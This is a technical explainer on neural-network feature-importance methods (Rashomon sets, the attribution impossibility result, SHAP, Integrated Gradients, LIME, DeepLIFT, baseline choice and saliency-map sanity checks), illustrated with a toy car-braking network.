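Suppose two inputs, a and b, are nearly always equal. The formulas 2a, a + b and 3a - b then give nearly the same predictions. Going by the weights, b has no effect in the first formula, both inputs matter equally in the second, and in the third a matters more and b lowers the output. The formula 3b - a predicts just as well, but its weights rank b above a.

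Suppose two correlated inputs, a and b, each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is ρ. Moving an amount t of weight from b to a changes the prediction by t·(a - b), and the mean square of this change is 2t²·(1 - ρ). At a correlation of 0.98, replacing a + b with 2a gives a mean squared change of 0.04, about 1% of the predictions' variance. The data therefore provide little evidence about which formula is better. In linear regression, the variance of the estimated difference between the two weights is 50 times larger at a correlation of 0.98 than when the inputs are uncorrelated.

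The braking network runs into the same problem if the car measures closeness twice, with a camera (a) and a radar (b). One version of the network, which is radar-led, computes

h1 = ReLU(3·x1 + a), h2 = ReLU(x1 - b), y = h1 - 3·h2

A camera-led version swaps a and b. Whenever the two sensors agree, both versions give exactly the same output as the original network.

| Version | Connection weights (camera, radar) | Output if both sensors report 0.5 | Output if the camera reports -0.5 and the radar 0.5 |
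|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-led | 1, 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Camera-led | 3, 1 | 2 | -1 |

The outputs are those at full confidence, where the connection weights describe the network correctly. A test drive on which the sensors always agreed would not reveal any difference between the two versions. But if dirt covered the camera, one car would brake and the other would release the brake. Unlike rescaling, this is a real difference between the networks, so a faithful importance score has to reflect it.

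### The Rashomon set

In *Statistical Modeling* (2001), the statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for the existence of many different, equally good models. The name comes from the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains that the effect was one of Breiman's main arguments against treating a fitted model as a description of the process behind the data. If many models fit equally well, the data can't show which one, if any, matches that process.

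Researchers now define a Rashomon set as all the models of a given type whose loss is within a chosen tolerance ε of the best one:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L* + ε }

Here L(f) is the loss of model f, and L* is the lowest loss that any model of that type achieves. For example, if the loss is the error rate, the lowest error rate is 5%, and the tolerance is one percentage point, then the set contains every model with an error rate of up to 6%.

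With such a set, one can report the range of an input's importance instead of a single value. In the sensor example, the camera's score is 1 in one network and 3 in the other. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) lists every good model in a family of small decision trees and finds each input's minimum and maximum importance. These values show which inputs are important to every good model (those with a high minimum) and which are important to none (those with a low maximum). Nobody can list all the good neural networks for a task this way. According to *VAR* (2025), researchers can so far only sample them, typically by training the same network many times.

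In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness within each pool: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. They then compared the most important features in pairs of networks with nearly equal accuracy, using only inputs that both networks classified the same way. On three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap in top features. The effects of the three sources differed less on two image datasets, but the image networks also had a different design, so the cause is unclear.

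Networks with nearly equal accuracy also labelled some images differently. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the networks averaged about 86% accuracy with standard deviations of at most half a percentage point, but for up to half of the images, at least two networks in a pool gave different labels.

*Agree to Disagree* (2021) found very little consistency in SHAP or Integrated Gradients explanations across networks that differed only in their random seed or data order. Explanations of support vector machines, a type of model whose training has a single best solution, were highly consistent. This suggests that much of the variation came from the randomness of network training.

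Feature importances can be more stable across training seeds for broad categories than for individual inputs. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compared explanations of route-planning networks trained from four seeds. Pairs of networks agreed on the most important stop only about half the time, but they agreed on the most important family of features between 63% and 99% of the time, depending on the network's design and how it handled constraints.

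### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, published in May 2026, argue that better methods can't remove this instability. Their theorem concerns rankings of inputs by global importance. They define three desirable properties:

- A ranking is faithful to a model if it puts input j above input k whenever j has the higher importance score in that model.
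- A ranking is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- A ranking is complete if it always puts one of any two inputs above the other, with no ties.

The theorem assumes what they call the Rashomon property. For any two inputs in a correlated group, some model gives the first input a higher score and some other model gives the second a higher score. Under that assumption, no ranking can have all three properties. The radar-led and camera-led networks are enough to show why:

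1. A complete ranking must put one sensor above the other. Suppose it puts the camera first.
2. A stable ranking is the same for every network, so it also puts the camera first for the radar-led network.
3. The radar-led network has a score of 3 for the radar and 1 for the camera, so a ranking that is faithful to it must put the radar first. This is a contradiction.
4. If the ranking had put the radar first in step 1, the camera-led network would have led to the same contradiction.

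Under these definitions, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness, because a ranking that is faithful to both networks has to change from one to the other. Completeness matters only if faithfulness is weakened to require just that a ranking never reverse the order of a network's scores. A tie meets this weaker standard because it places no feature above another. Caraker and colleagues use this standard when they present ties as the solution.

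They also show when the Rashomon property must hold. Suppose two inputs are interchangeable in the data and the type of model allows one to swap them. If a good model relies on the two inputs unequally, swapping them produces an equally good model with the two scores exchanged. Neural networks allow this swap because one can exchange the first-layer weights of any two inputs.

Real inputs are rarely identical, and correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable. Caraker and colleagues tested this on gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. They trained 50 such models on a breast cancer dataset with 30 measurements of cell samples. Two of the measurements, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between models,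 close to the 50% expected by chance. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but swapped places in only 2% of comparisons, because one measurement was clearly more important. On a set of loan records, none of the three correlated pairs changed order.

The swapping argument doesn't depend on correlation, so it also applies to two unrelated inputs of equal importance. Correlation lets the order flip even when the inputs' true effects differ. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.5, the flips stopped once the effects differed by 0.2. At a correlation of 0.99, the order still flipped 48% of the time when the effects differed by 1. The results for a correlation of 0.9 conflict. For a difference of 0.2, one table gives a flip rate of 48% and another gives zero, so the point at which rankings become stable is uncertain.

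### What the computer check covers

Caraker and colleagues verified their mathematics in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas, all fully proved, and 16 axioms. The proof of the central impossibility result assumes only the Rashomon property and uses none of these axioms. Writing the proofs in Lean also revealed two contradictions in the original axioms, which they then fixed.

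Lean checks that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but not that the assumptions describe real models. This matters most for the results about gradient-boosted trees. A companion paper by the same researchers, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026), describes how such trees come to rely more on one of two correlated features, *a* and *b*. If the first tree happens to use *a*, it removes part of the signal that the two features share. The remaining errors give feature *a* a slight advantage in later trees, and this advantage accumulates.

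The main paper states this account as axioms about how often trees use each feature, and derives from them that the feature chosen first will be 1/(1 - ρ²) times as important as its partner, where ρ is the correlation between the two. At a correlation of 0.9 the formula gives 5.3, but the measured ratio of how often the trees used the two features was 2.0 for trees with a single split, 1.3 at depth three and 1.9 at depth six. Caraker and colleagues describe their quantitative bounds as order-of-magnitude predictions.

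None of these figures applies to neural networks, which adjust all their weights together instead of adding one tree at a time. The paper gives no formula for the ratio in networks. It says only that the impossibility holds whenever training makes one input in a correlated group dominant, and that random starting weights can make any of them dominant.

### How often rankings change

Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets to find out how common unstable rankings are. They trained 20 gradient-boosted tree models on each dataset, using different random seeds, and ranked the features by their average SHAP values. They counted a dataset as unstable if, for at least one pair of features with a correlation above 0.5, at least three of the 20 models ranked the two in the opposite order from the majority. By this measure, 52 of the datasets (68%) were unstable. The figure was 35% for datasets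 with fewer than 20 features and 93% for those with 20 or more.

According to the paper's introduction, the "most important feature" changes in 68% of the datasets, but the survey counted any correlated pair, including those near the bottom of the ranking. Datasets with more features have more pairs, and so more chances to count as unstable.

Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative estimate because 20 models are too few to detect many unstable pairs. But chance can push the figure up. They calculate that a pair whose order reverses in only 5% of models has a 7.5% chance of meeting the survey's standard for instability. If a dataset had 30 such pairs and they varied independently, it would have about a 90% chance of counting as unstable. The survey is good evidence that retraining often changes some part of a ranking, but weaker evidence about how often it changes the part users care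 about.

The survey included no neural networks. The paper's evidence about them comes mainly from 20 small networks trained on the breast cancer data. Of the 435 possible pairs of features, 380 (87%) were unstable, compared with 162 (37%) for the tree models. The features "worst perimeter" and "worst area" switched order in 40% of comparisons.

Some of this variation could have come from SHAP itself. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that common versions estimate their scores by random sampling, so they can give different results for the same network and input. Caraker and colleagues checked this by explaining one fixed network 20 times, and only 11% of the pairs were unstable. Retraining therefore seems to have caused most of the variation. Part of it may still be due to the data split, because each seed also changed which data were used for training and testing. For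 the tree models, using the same test set throughout reduced the number of unstable pairs from 162 to 102.

Correlation between features can't explain all the instability in these networks. By the paper's grouping, 69% of the pairs, or about 301, consist of features from the same correlated group, so at least 79 of the 380 unstable pairs must combine features from different groups. Caraker and colleagues suggest that networks have more equally good solutions than tree models do and spread information across many hidden units, but they did not test these explanations.

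### Averaging over many networks

The remedy that Caraker and colleagues propose is to train M models from different seeds, score the inputs in each one, and average the scores:

average score of input j = (1/M) · Σ (score of j in model i)

They call this method DASH, for Diversified Aggregation of SHAP. *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling* (2023) had already proposed combining several models to get consistent explanations. Averaging the scores from the radar-led and camera-led networks ties the two sensors at 2. If the models are independent and a score has variance σ² from one model to the next, the average over M models has variance σ²/M. This holds for both neural networks and trees.

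The average must be of scores, not weights. Averaging the weights of the original braking network with those of a copy that lists h2 first would give two identical hidden units, each computing ReLU(2·x1) with an outgoing weight of -1. The resulting network ignores pedestrians and never brakes, even though both networks being averaged work correctly.

Two averages are rarely exactly equal, so averaging alone doesn't produce ties. If two inputs are interchangeable, each is equally likely to come out slightly ahead, however many models one trains. Caraker and colleagues therefore divide the average difference between two inputs' scores by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of models, and report a tie if the result is below 1.96. If the differences across 25 models have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error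 is 0.1, so an average difference of 0.1 counts as a tie and one of 0.3 does not.

More models are needed when the two inputs are closer in importance. To keep the chance of reversing their true order to about 5%, one must average roughly 2.71·(σ/Δ)² models, where Δ is the true difference in importance and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across models. If Δ is half of σ, 11 models are enough. For worst perimeter and worst area in the tree models, Δ was only about 0.15 of σ, so the formula gives about 120. Averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate for this pair only from 45% to 30%. The reported rate fell to zero with 50 models, but only 50 were available, so every average presumably used the same 50.

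But averaging generally worked well for the tree models. In the companion paper's tests on the breast cancer data, it raised the stability of the full ranking from 0.38 to 0.93, where 1 means perfect agreement. The averaged models differed in both their settings and their seeds. Varying only the seeds raised stability to 0.86, so most of the benefit came from averaging independently trained models.

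Averaging attributions across models can hide disagreement between them. If half the models rely entirely on the camera and half entirely on the radar, the average looks the same as if every model used both equally. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing any averaged attribution with a measure of spread, such as the standard deviation or how often each feature ranks among the most important.

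More seriously, the average no longer describes the network that made the decision. Suppose a car running the radar-led network brakes when the camera reading is -0.5 and the radar reading is 0.5. The average gives the two sensors equal importance, which would suggest that the readings cancel out and the brake doesn't move. An engineer who wants to know why this car braked needs the scores from its own network, 1 for the camera and 3 for the radar. Similarly, a lender who has to tell an applicant why they were refused needs the scores from the network that made that decision.

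Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and distinguish between explaining one model and explaining what models of its type tend to learn. Five interchangeable features have 120 possible orders, and reporting a tie discards the order that a particular model has. They argue that this order is unreliable because it would change if someone retrained the model. But for a network that has already made a decision, the order is a fact about that network, even if retraining would change it. For tasks such as debugging a deployed model, they recommend reporting the model's own scores alongside the average, with a warning that the model's scores are unstable.

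## Measuring importance from the network's behaviour

Rescaling or reordering a network's hidden units does not change a score that depends only on the network's outputs. Such a score also reflects the activation functions and biases, which path products leave out. Researchers compute these scores by changing the inputs and measuring how the output responds. The methods differ in which inputs they change, what they change them to, and whether they change them one at a time or together.

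### Gradients

The gradient is the slope of the output with respect to each input, at the actual input:

g_i = ∂f/∂x_i

Here f is the network's output. The slope measures how the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. At (1, 0.5) both of the braking network's hidden units are active, so the output is four times closeness. The slope is therefore 0 for confidence and 4 for closeness.

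Gradients take little computation. After computing the output, the software works backwards through the network once to get the slopes for all the inputs, however many there are. Koenen and Wright note that this uses the same tools as training.

Multiplying each slope by the value of its input gives a score called gradient × input. The scores here are 0 and 2. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) that this product implicitly compares the input with a baseline of all zeros.

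An input can matter a lot even where its slope is zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 - ReLU(1 - x). The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero even though x is responsible for the whole output. The braking network has the same problem at (-1, 0.5). Both hidden units are inactive there, so both slopes are zero, but raising confidence to 1 would raise the output to 2.

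### Permutation importance

Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced in 2001, is a global score. One measures the network's average loss on a dataset, then shuffles the values of a single feature among the examples and measures the loss again:

importance of j = (average loss with feature j shuffled) - (average loss on the original data)

The result shows how much the network's accuracy depends on having the right value of that feature. The method requires running the whole dataset through the network once per feature, or several times if one averages over different shuffles. In *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, Oh (2025) gives the example of a network that predicts house prices in Boston. Its average error was about $2,330, and shuffling the percentage of residents labelled "lower status" in the dataset increased the error by about $3,000.

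Suppose the braking network's data consist of the four points (±1, ±0.5), equally often, and its outputs on them are exactly right. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* that, with a perfect predictor and a squared loss, a feature's permutation importance equals the mean squared change in the output when one redraws that feature. Here, a redrawn value of either feature differs from the original half the time. Flipping confidence changes the output by 2 at every point, so the importance of confidence is ½·4 = 2. Flipping closeness changes the output by 4 when confidence is 1 and by 0 when it is -1, so the squared change averages 8 and the importance of closeness is ½·8 = 4.

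These importances depend on the assumption that the network predicts perfectly. If the right output were always zero, the network's average squared error on these points would be 2, and shuffling either input would not change it. Both inputs would have an importance of zero, although the network would still use them in the same way. So permutation importance measures how much an input contributes to the network's accuracy, which can differ from how much it changes the output.

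### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan designed Integrated Gradients to avoid the problem of flat regions. One chooses a baseline x', draws a straight line from it to the actual input x, and averages the slopes along the line:

IG_i = (x_i - x'_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x' + α·(x - x')) dα

Here α is the fraction of the way from the baseline to the input. The scores divide up the change in output as all the inputs move together from their baseline to their actual values. They always add up to f(x) - f(x'), a property called completeness.

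For the decision at (1, 0.5), the baseline is (0, 0), which stands for a half-trusted sensor and a pedestrian at medium distance. Both hidden units are active along the whole line, so the slope stays at 0 for confidence and 4 for closeness. Confidence scores 1·0 = 0 and closeness scores 0.5·4 = 2.

With the baseline (-1, 0), which represents an untrusted sensor and a pedestrian at medium distance, both hidden units start inactive. The first becomes active 6/13 of the way along the line and the second at 2/3.

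| Part of the line | Length | Slope for confidence | Slope for closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither unit active | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Only h1 active | 0.21 | 3 | 1 |
| Both units active | 0.33 | 0 | 4 |

The average slope is about 0.62 for confidence and 1.54 for closeness. Confidence moves by 2 and closeness by 0.5, so the scores are 1.23 and 0.77. The output at both baselines is 0, so both pairs of scores add up to 2.

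Software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line, each of which requires one gradient calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They recommend checking the total. With ten points, the second calculation gives 1.2 and 0.9, which add up to 2.1 instead of 2, a sign that it needs more points.

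### Shapley values

Shapley values come from a 1953 result in game theory about how to divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a network, one starts from the baseline, switches the inputs to their actual values one at a time, and credits each input with the change it produces. Because the credit depends on the order, one averages over every possible order. As a formula,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|!·(d - |S| - 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) - v(S) ]

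where d is the number of inputs, S runs over all the sets of inputs that don't contain i, and v(S) is the output when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are missing. The factor in front is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i.

With two inputs there are only two orders. With (0, 0) as the baseline, the braking network's outputs are f(0, 0) = 0, f(1, 0) = 0, f(0, 0.5) = 0.5 and f(1, 0.5) = 2.

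- If confidence changes first, it adds 0 and closeness then adds 2.
- If closeness changes first, it adds 0.5 and confidence then adds 1.5.

The averages are 0.75 for confidence and 1.25 for closeness. With the baseline (-1, 0), changing either input alone leaves the output at 0, so the input changed last is credited with the full change of 2. Each input's average is therefore 1.

Shapley values are popular largely because of a uniqueness theorem. They are the only scores that add up to the total, are equal for interchangeable inputs, are zero for an input that never changes v, and add when two value functions are added. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used a version of this theorem to argue for Shapley values over several existing methods, and called their approach SHAP. But the theorem applies only once v has been chosen, so it does not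 determine how to treat a missing input.

Integrated Gradients also has a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only method based on a single path from baseline to input that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can still disagree when they share a baseline, because Integrated Gradients changes all the inputs together, while computing Shapley values changes them one at a time. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with the function min(x1, x2), the input (1, 3) and a baseline of zero. Integrated Gradients attributes the whole output to x1, since x1 is the smaller number along the whole path, while the Shapley values are ½ each. They call a preference for either answer "somewhat subjective".

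Calculating Shapley values exactly for d inputs requires the network's output for all 2^d combinations of present and missing inputs, which is about a million for 20 inputs. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method for arbitrary models, evaluates a sample of these combinations and estimates the Shapley values from the results by regression.

### LIME and DeepLIFT

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model, usually a linear one, to the network's behaviour near one input. It generates altered versions of the input, runs the network on each, and gives more weight in the fit to versions closer to the original. The fitted model's coefficients are the importance scores.

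Suppose the altered versions of (1, 0.5) replace one or both inputs with zero. If the original gets a weight of 1, the versions with one replacement get 0.5 and the version with two gets 0.25, the best-fitting linear model gives confidence a score of 1 and closeness a score of 1.5. These add up to more than the output of 2, because a linear model can't reproduce the switch. The scores depend on the weights, which the user has to choose. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights, with no penalty for complexity, gives exactly the Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses this regression.

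Shrikumar and colleagues' DeepLIFT method compares every unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, which serves as the baseline. Its basic version, the Rescale rule, replaces the slope of each activation function with the change in the function's output divided by the change in its input. From the baseline (-1, 0), the sum inside h1's ReLU rises by 6.5 while its output rises by 3.5, so the ratio is 3.5/6.5. The ratio for h2 is 0.5/1.5. Confidence rises by 2, so its score is 2·(3·3.5/6.5 - 3·0.5/1.5) = 1.23. The score for closeness is 0.77.

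These scores match those of Integrated Gradients, as they always do in a ReLU network with one hidden layer and a linear output, but DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass. A second version, RevealCancel, treats positive and negative influences on a unit separately to approximate Shapley values more closely. It gives 0.75 and 1.25 from the baseline (0, 0), exactly matching the Shapley values. From the baseline (-1, 0), it gives 0.98 and 1.02, while the Shapley values are both 1.

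Sources disagree about whether DeepLIFT always gives the same scores to networks that compute the same function. A table in the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, lists the Rescale rule as having this property, while *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that DeepLIFT lacks it. A counterexample from Sundararajan and colleagues settles the question. These two networks have the same output for every input:

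f = ReLU(ReLU(x1) - 1 - ReLU(x2))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x1 - 1) - ReLU(x2))

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives attributions of 1.5 and -0.5 for f but 2 and -1 for g. Integrated Gradients gives 1.5 and -0.5 for both. DeepLIFT's attributions therefore still depend partly on how a network computes its output.

### The scores side by side

The table collects the results for the braking network. Every row except the permutation row explains the decision at (1, 0.5).

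| Method | Comparison | Confidence | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A tiny change in one input | 0 | 4 |
| Permutation importance | Each input redrawn from the four data points | 2 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (0, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (-1, 0) | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| Shapley values | (0, 0) | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| Shapley values | (-1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
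| LIME, with the weights above | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.5 |

Some of the numbers differ because they are in different units. The gradient is a rate of change, the permutation score is a squared change, and the Integrated Gradients and Shapley scores are shares of the output of 2. But even among those shares, the share for confidence ranges from zero to more than 60%.

All of these scores are calculated correctly. Confidence has a gradient of zero because a slightly less reliable sensor would not have changed how hard the car braked. Its score is 1.23 with the baseline (-1, 0) because the car would not have braked at all with a completely unreliable sensor. An engineer could need to know either of these facts about the network.

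Sarpong and Commey make the same point with the function x1·x2 at (1, 1). Integrated Gradients assigns ½ to each input when the baseline is (0, 0), but 1 to x2 and 0 to x1 when the baseline is (1, 0). They argue that a disagreement between two methods is informative about the model only if the methods use the same baseline, path from it, and treatment of missing inputs. They advise checking these settings before reporting a disagreement, and also checking that both methods explain the same output and that neither has a large approximation error.

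### Choosing a baseline

Someone who asks why the car braked usually has an alternative in mind, and the baseline should match it. If they want to know why the car braked harder than it would have for a distant pedestrian, the baseline should be (1, -0.5). Integrated Gradients and Shapley values then both give closeness a score of 4. Both give confidence a score of 0, because they always give 0 to an input that equals its baseline value.

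A well-chosen baseline can also explain why nothing happened. At (-1, 0.5), the brake does not move. Integrated Gradients from (0, 0) gives both inputs zero, which explains little. With the baseline (1, 0), which represents a trusted sensor, the Shapley values are -1 for confidence and 1 for closeness. The nearer pedestrian contributed towards braking, and the unreliable sensor cancelled that effect.

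Most networks offer no such obvious alternative, and researchers disagree about which baseline to use. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend one that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image. Sarpong and Commey consider a zero baseline almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. One problem with a black baseline is that black pixels always score zero, even if the network relies on their being black.

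In tabular data, the meaning of zero can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that with a zero baseline, the score for a person's gender depends on which gender the dataset codes as zero. The coding makes no difference when the baseline is the average.

Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a score. Oh's own method passes an input's contributions forward through the weights from an implicit baseline of zero. For one predicted house price of about $29,060, it gave the percentage of "lower status" residents a score of -$8,560, whereas SHAP gave it +$2,140. Oh had rescaled the inputs to run from 0 to 1, so zero meant the lowest percentage in the dataset, and relative to that, this district's percentage lowered the predicted price. SHAP compared the district with the average one, which had a higher percentage, so the score was positive.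 Oh warns that the scores from the two methods have different meanings.

Another option is to average the scores over many baselines. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the version of SHAP that fills in missing inputs from a background dataset does exactly this. With the four data points as the background, the scores for (1, 0.5) are:

| Baseline | Confidence | Closeness |
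|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |
| (1, -0.5) | 0 | 4 |
| (-1, 0.5) | 2 | 0 |
| (-1, -0.5) | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Expected Gradients does the same for Integrated Gradients, and *FRInGe* (2026) reports that this makes the scores more stable in practice. But an average over baselines still depends on the choice of background data. If the background contained only the two points with a trusted sensor, the scores would be 0 and 2.

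Testing how faithful explanations are may not help researchers choose a baseline. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) compared a zero baseline with an average one on two physics problems and found no meaningful difference in faithfulness. It advises researchers to report the baseline together with the scores.

### Replacing missing inputs independently or realistically

Permutation importance and Shapley values both need replacements for an input's actual value. One can draw them independently, from anywhere in the dataset, or draw only values that are realistic given the other inputs. For Shapley values, these options correspond to two definitions of v(S):

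independent: v(S) = the average of f, with the missing inputs drawn regardless of the known ones

realistic: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over cases that share the known values

Many papers call these the interventional (or marginal) and conditional versions, but the terms are not standard. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025), for example, reserves "interventional" for replacements that follow the causal structure of the data.

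The two versions agree if the inputs are independent, but they can differ sharply if the inputs are correlated. At full confidence, the radar-led network from the previous section computes the camera reading plus three times the radar reading. Suppose the two readings are always equal, at 0.5 half the time and -0.5 the other half. The table gives the Shapley values for a decision where both readings are 0.5, and the mean squared change in output from redrawing each sensor's reading.

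| Score | Replacement | Camera | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | Independent | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Shapley values | Realistic | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared change | Independent | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Mean squared change | Realistic | 0 | 0 |

With realistic replacements, a camera reading of 0.5 implies a radar reading of 0.5, so the expected output is 2 once the camera reading is known. Whichever sensor comes first in the order is credited with the full 2, so each sensor's average is 1. The sensors get the same scores in the camera-led network, and would in a network that ignored the camera and computed four times the radar reading. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* gives a similar example, in which a feature with zero weight in a linear model scores as high as a correlated feature that the model uses.

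The mean squared changes are zero because neither sensor has any information that the other lacks. A reader could wrongly conclude that the network needs neither of them.

Independent replacements distinguish between the networks, but they require running the networks on inputs that never occur in the data, such as a camera reading of -0.5 with a radar reading of 0.5. Borgonovo and colleagues mention shuffled datasets that contain retired children and people who finished school before they were born. Training does not ensure that a network responds sensibly to such inputs, so importance scores may partly reflect arbitrary responses.

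Borgonovo and colleagues address this problem by converting each feature's values to a bell-curve scale, predicting the feature from the others, and shuffling only the prediction errors. They then add the shuffled errors back to the predictions and convert the results to the original scale. The new data have the same distribution as the old if the dependence between the features follows a Gaussian copula, a standard model of dependence.

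Replacing inputs with realistic values requires a model of how the inputs depend on each other. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) concludes that all the alternatives to simple shuffling need extra computation, either to retrain the network or to build a model of the inputs. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that the conditional version of Shapley values is highly sensitive to sparse data and can produce counterintuitive scores.

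Independent replacements are usually better for explaining what a particular network computes. They show that the radar-led car depends mainly on its radar, which an engineer would need to know if the radar failed. Realistic replacements are better for finding out which measurements carry information, for example when deciding whether a car needs both sensors.

### Current practice for tabular data

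Shapley values and feature importance are now routine in some industries. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey conducted with the Financial Conduct Authority, found that 75% of firms were already using AI. *The Bank of England and the FCA's survey on AI*, a summary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, reports that 81% of the respondents using AI used an explainability method, with feature importance and Shapley values the most popular.

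For tabular data, the usual method depends on the type of model. For ensembles of decision trees, TreeSHAP uses the structure of the trees to compute exact Shapley values quickly. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) explains that exact calculation is generally feasible only for models whose structure allows such shortcuts, including linear models. For most neural networks, practitioners have to estimate the values, often with Kernel SHAP.

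Estimating Shapley values can be slow. In *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), Kernel SHAP took 4,016 seconds to explain 50 predictions on a car dataset. The paper's model, a pretrained network that outputs Shapley values along with its predictions, took 0.08 seconds and closely matched the Kernel SHAP values (R² = 0.956).

Researchers disagree about how to treat missing inputs. Sarpong and Commey recommend TreeSHAP with independent replacements by default, and the conditional version when a correlation between features is structural and meaningful. But *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Lundberg and Lee's original paper added to the confusion by defining SHAP with conditional expectations and then assuming independent features to make the calculation practical. A report of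 SHAP values is therefore ambiguous unless it states how missing inputs were treated.

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist to remove such ambiguities. In their example of a credit model, the report would state that the scores explain the predicted probability of default, that the baseline is a sample of 1,000 training records, and that replacements are independent. It would also warn that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71.

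### Language models

A word has no numerical value to increase slightly or replace with an average, so these methods need adapting for language models. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the gradient methods work on those numbers. If a token's embedding were (2, -1) and the slopes of the output with respect to those numbers were 0.3 and 0.1, its gradient × input score would be 2·0.3 - 1·0.1 = 0.5. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Occlusion is easier to adapt, because one can mask a token just as one masks part of an image.

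Integrated Gradients also needs a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues used an embedding of all zeros, which doesn't correspond to any word. They argued that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings.

The output must also be defined, since a response usually contains many tokens. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) fixes both the prompt and the response before scoring the prompt's tokens. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) computes a separate set of scores for each generated token, then averages them. It keeps the scores for the prompt and discards those for the tokens the model has already written. Discarding those scores leaves out part of the explanation whenever a model writes out its reasoning before answering, because the final answer may depend heavily on the written steps.

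No single method has become standard. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* includes gradient × input, a gradient-based version of SHAP, LIME and occlusion in its comparisons. Researchers also use AttnLRP, which adapts layer-wise relevance propagation to transformers. It starts with the output and passes it backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed it in proportion to their contributions. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) uses AttnLRP for long prompts because it is fast and concentrates the scores on few tokens. *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) compares AttnLRP with gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and another relevance method called RelP.

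Shapley values are harder to apply to text. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 2^1000 combinations of present and missing tokens, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the amount of computation SHAP needs for long texts limits its use. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) says that its authors know of no well-founded theory of Shapley values for open-ended text generation.

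Scoring whole passages instead of tokens takes less computation, for instance when the goal is to find which of several documents an answer came from. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) describes TokenShapley, which compares the model's activations for each word of the answer with those for each word of the documents, then adds up the positive scores within each passage. Despite its name, TokenShapley measures similarity between activations, so a high score does not mean that the answer would have been different without the passage.

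## Tests of whether importance scores describe the network

An importance score can be calculated correctly and still mislead people about the network. For most real networks, nobody knows what the correct scores are, so researchers test scores indirectly, such as by damaging a network to see whether its explanation changes.

### Randomising the weights

An explanation of a trained network should depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether this is true of saliency maps, which are pictures that show each pixel's importance score. They pointed out that an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a trained network, produces pictures much like some saliency maps.

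"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" takes trained image classifiers and, in its main test, replaces their weights with random ones, one layer at a time, from the output back to the input. After each step, it computes the saliency map again and compares it with the original. If a method's maps barely change, they can't be describing what the network learned.

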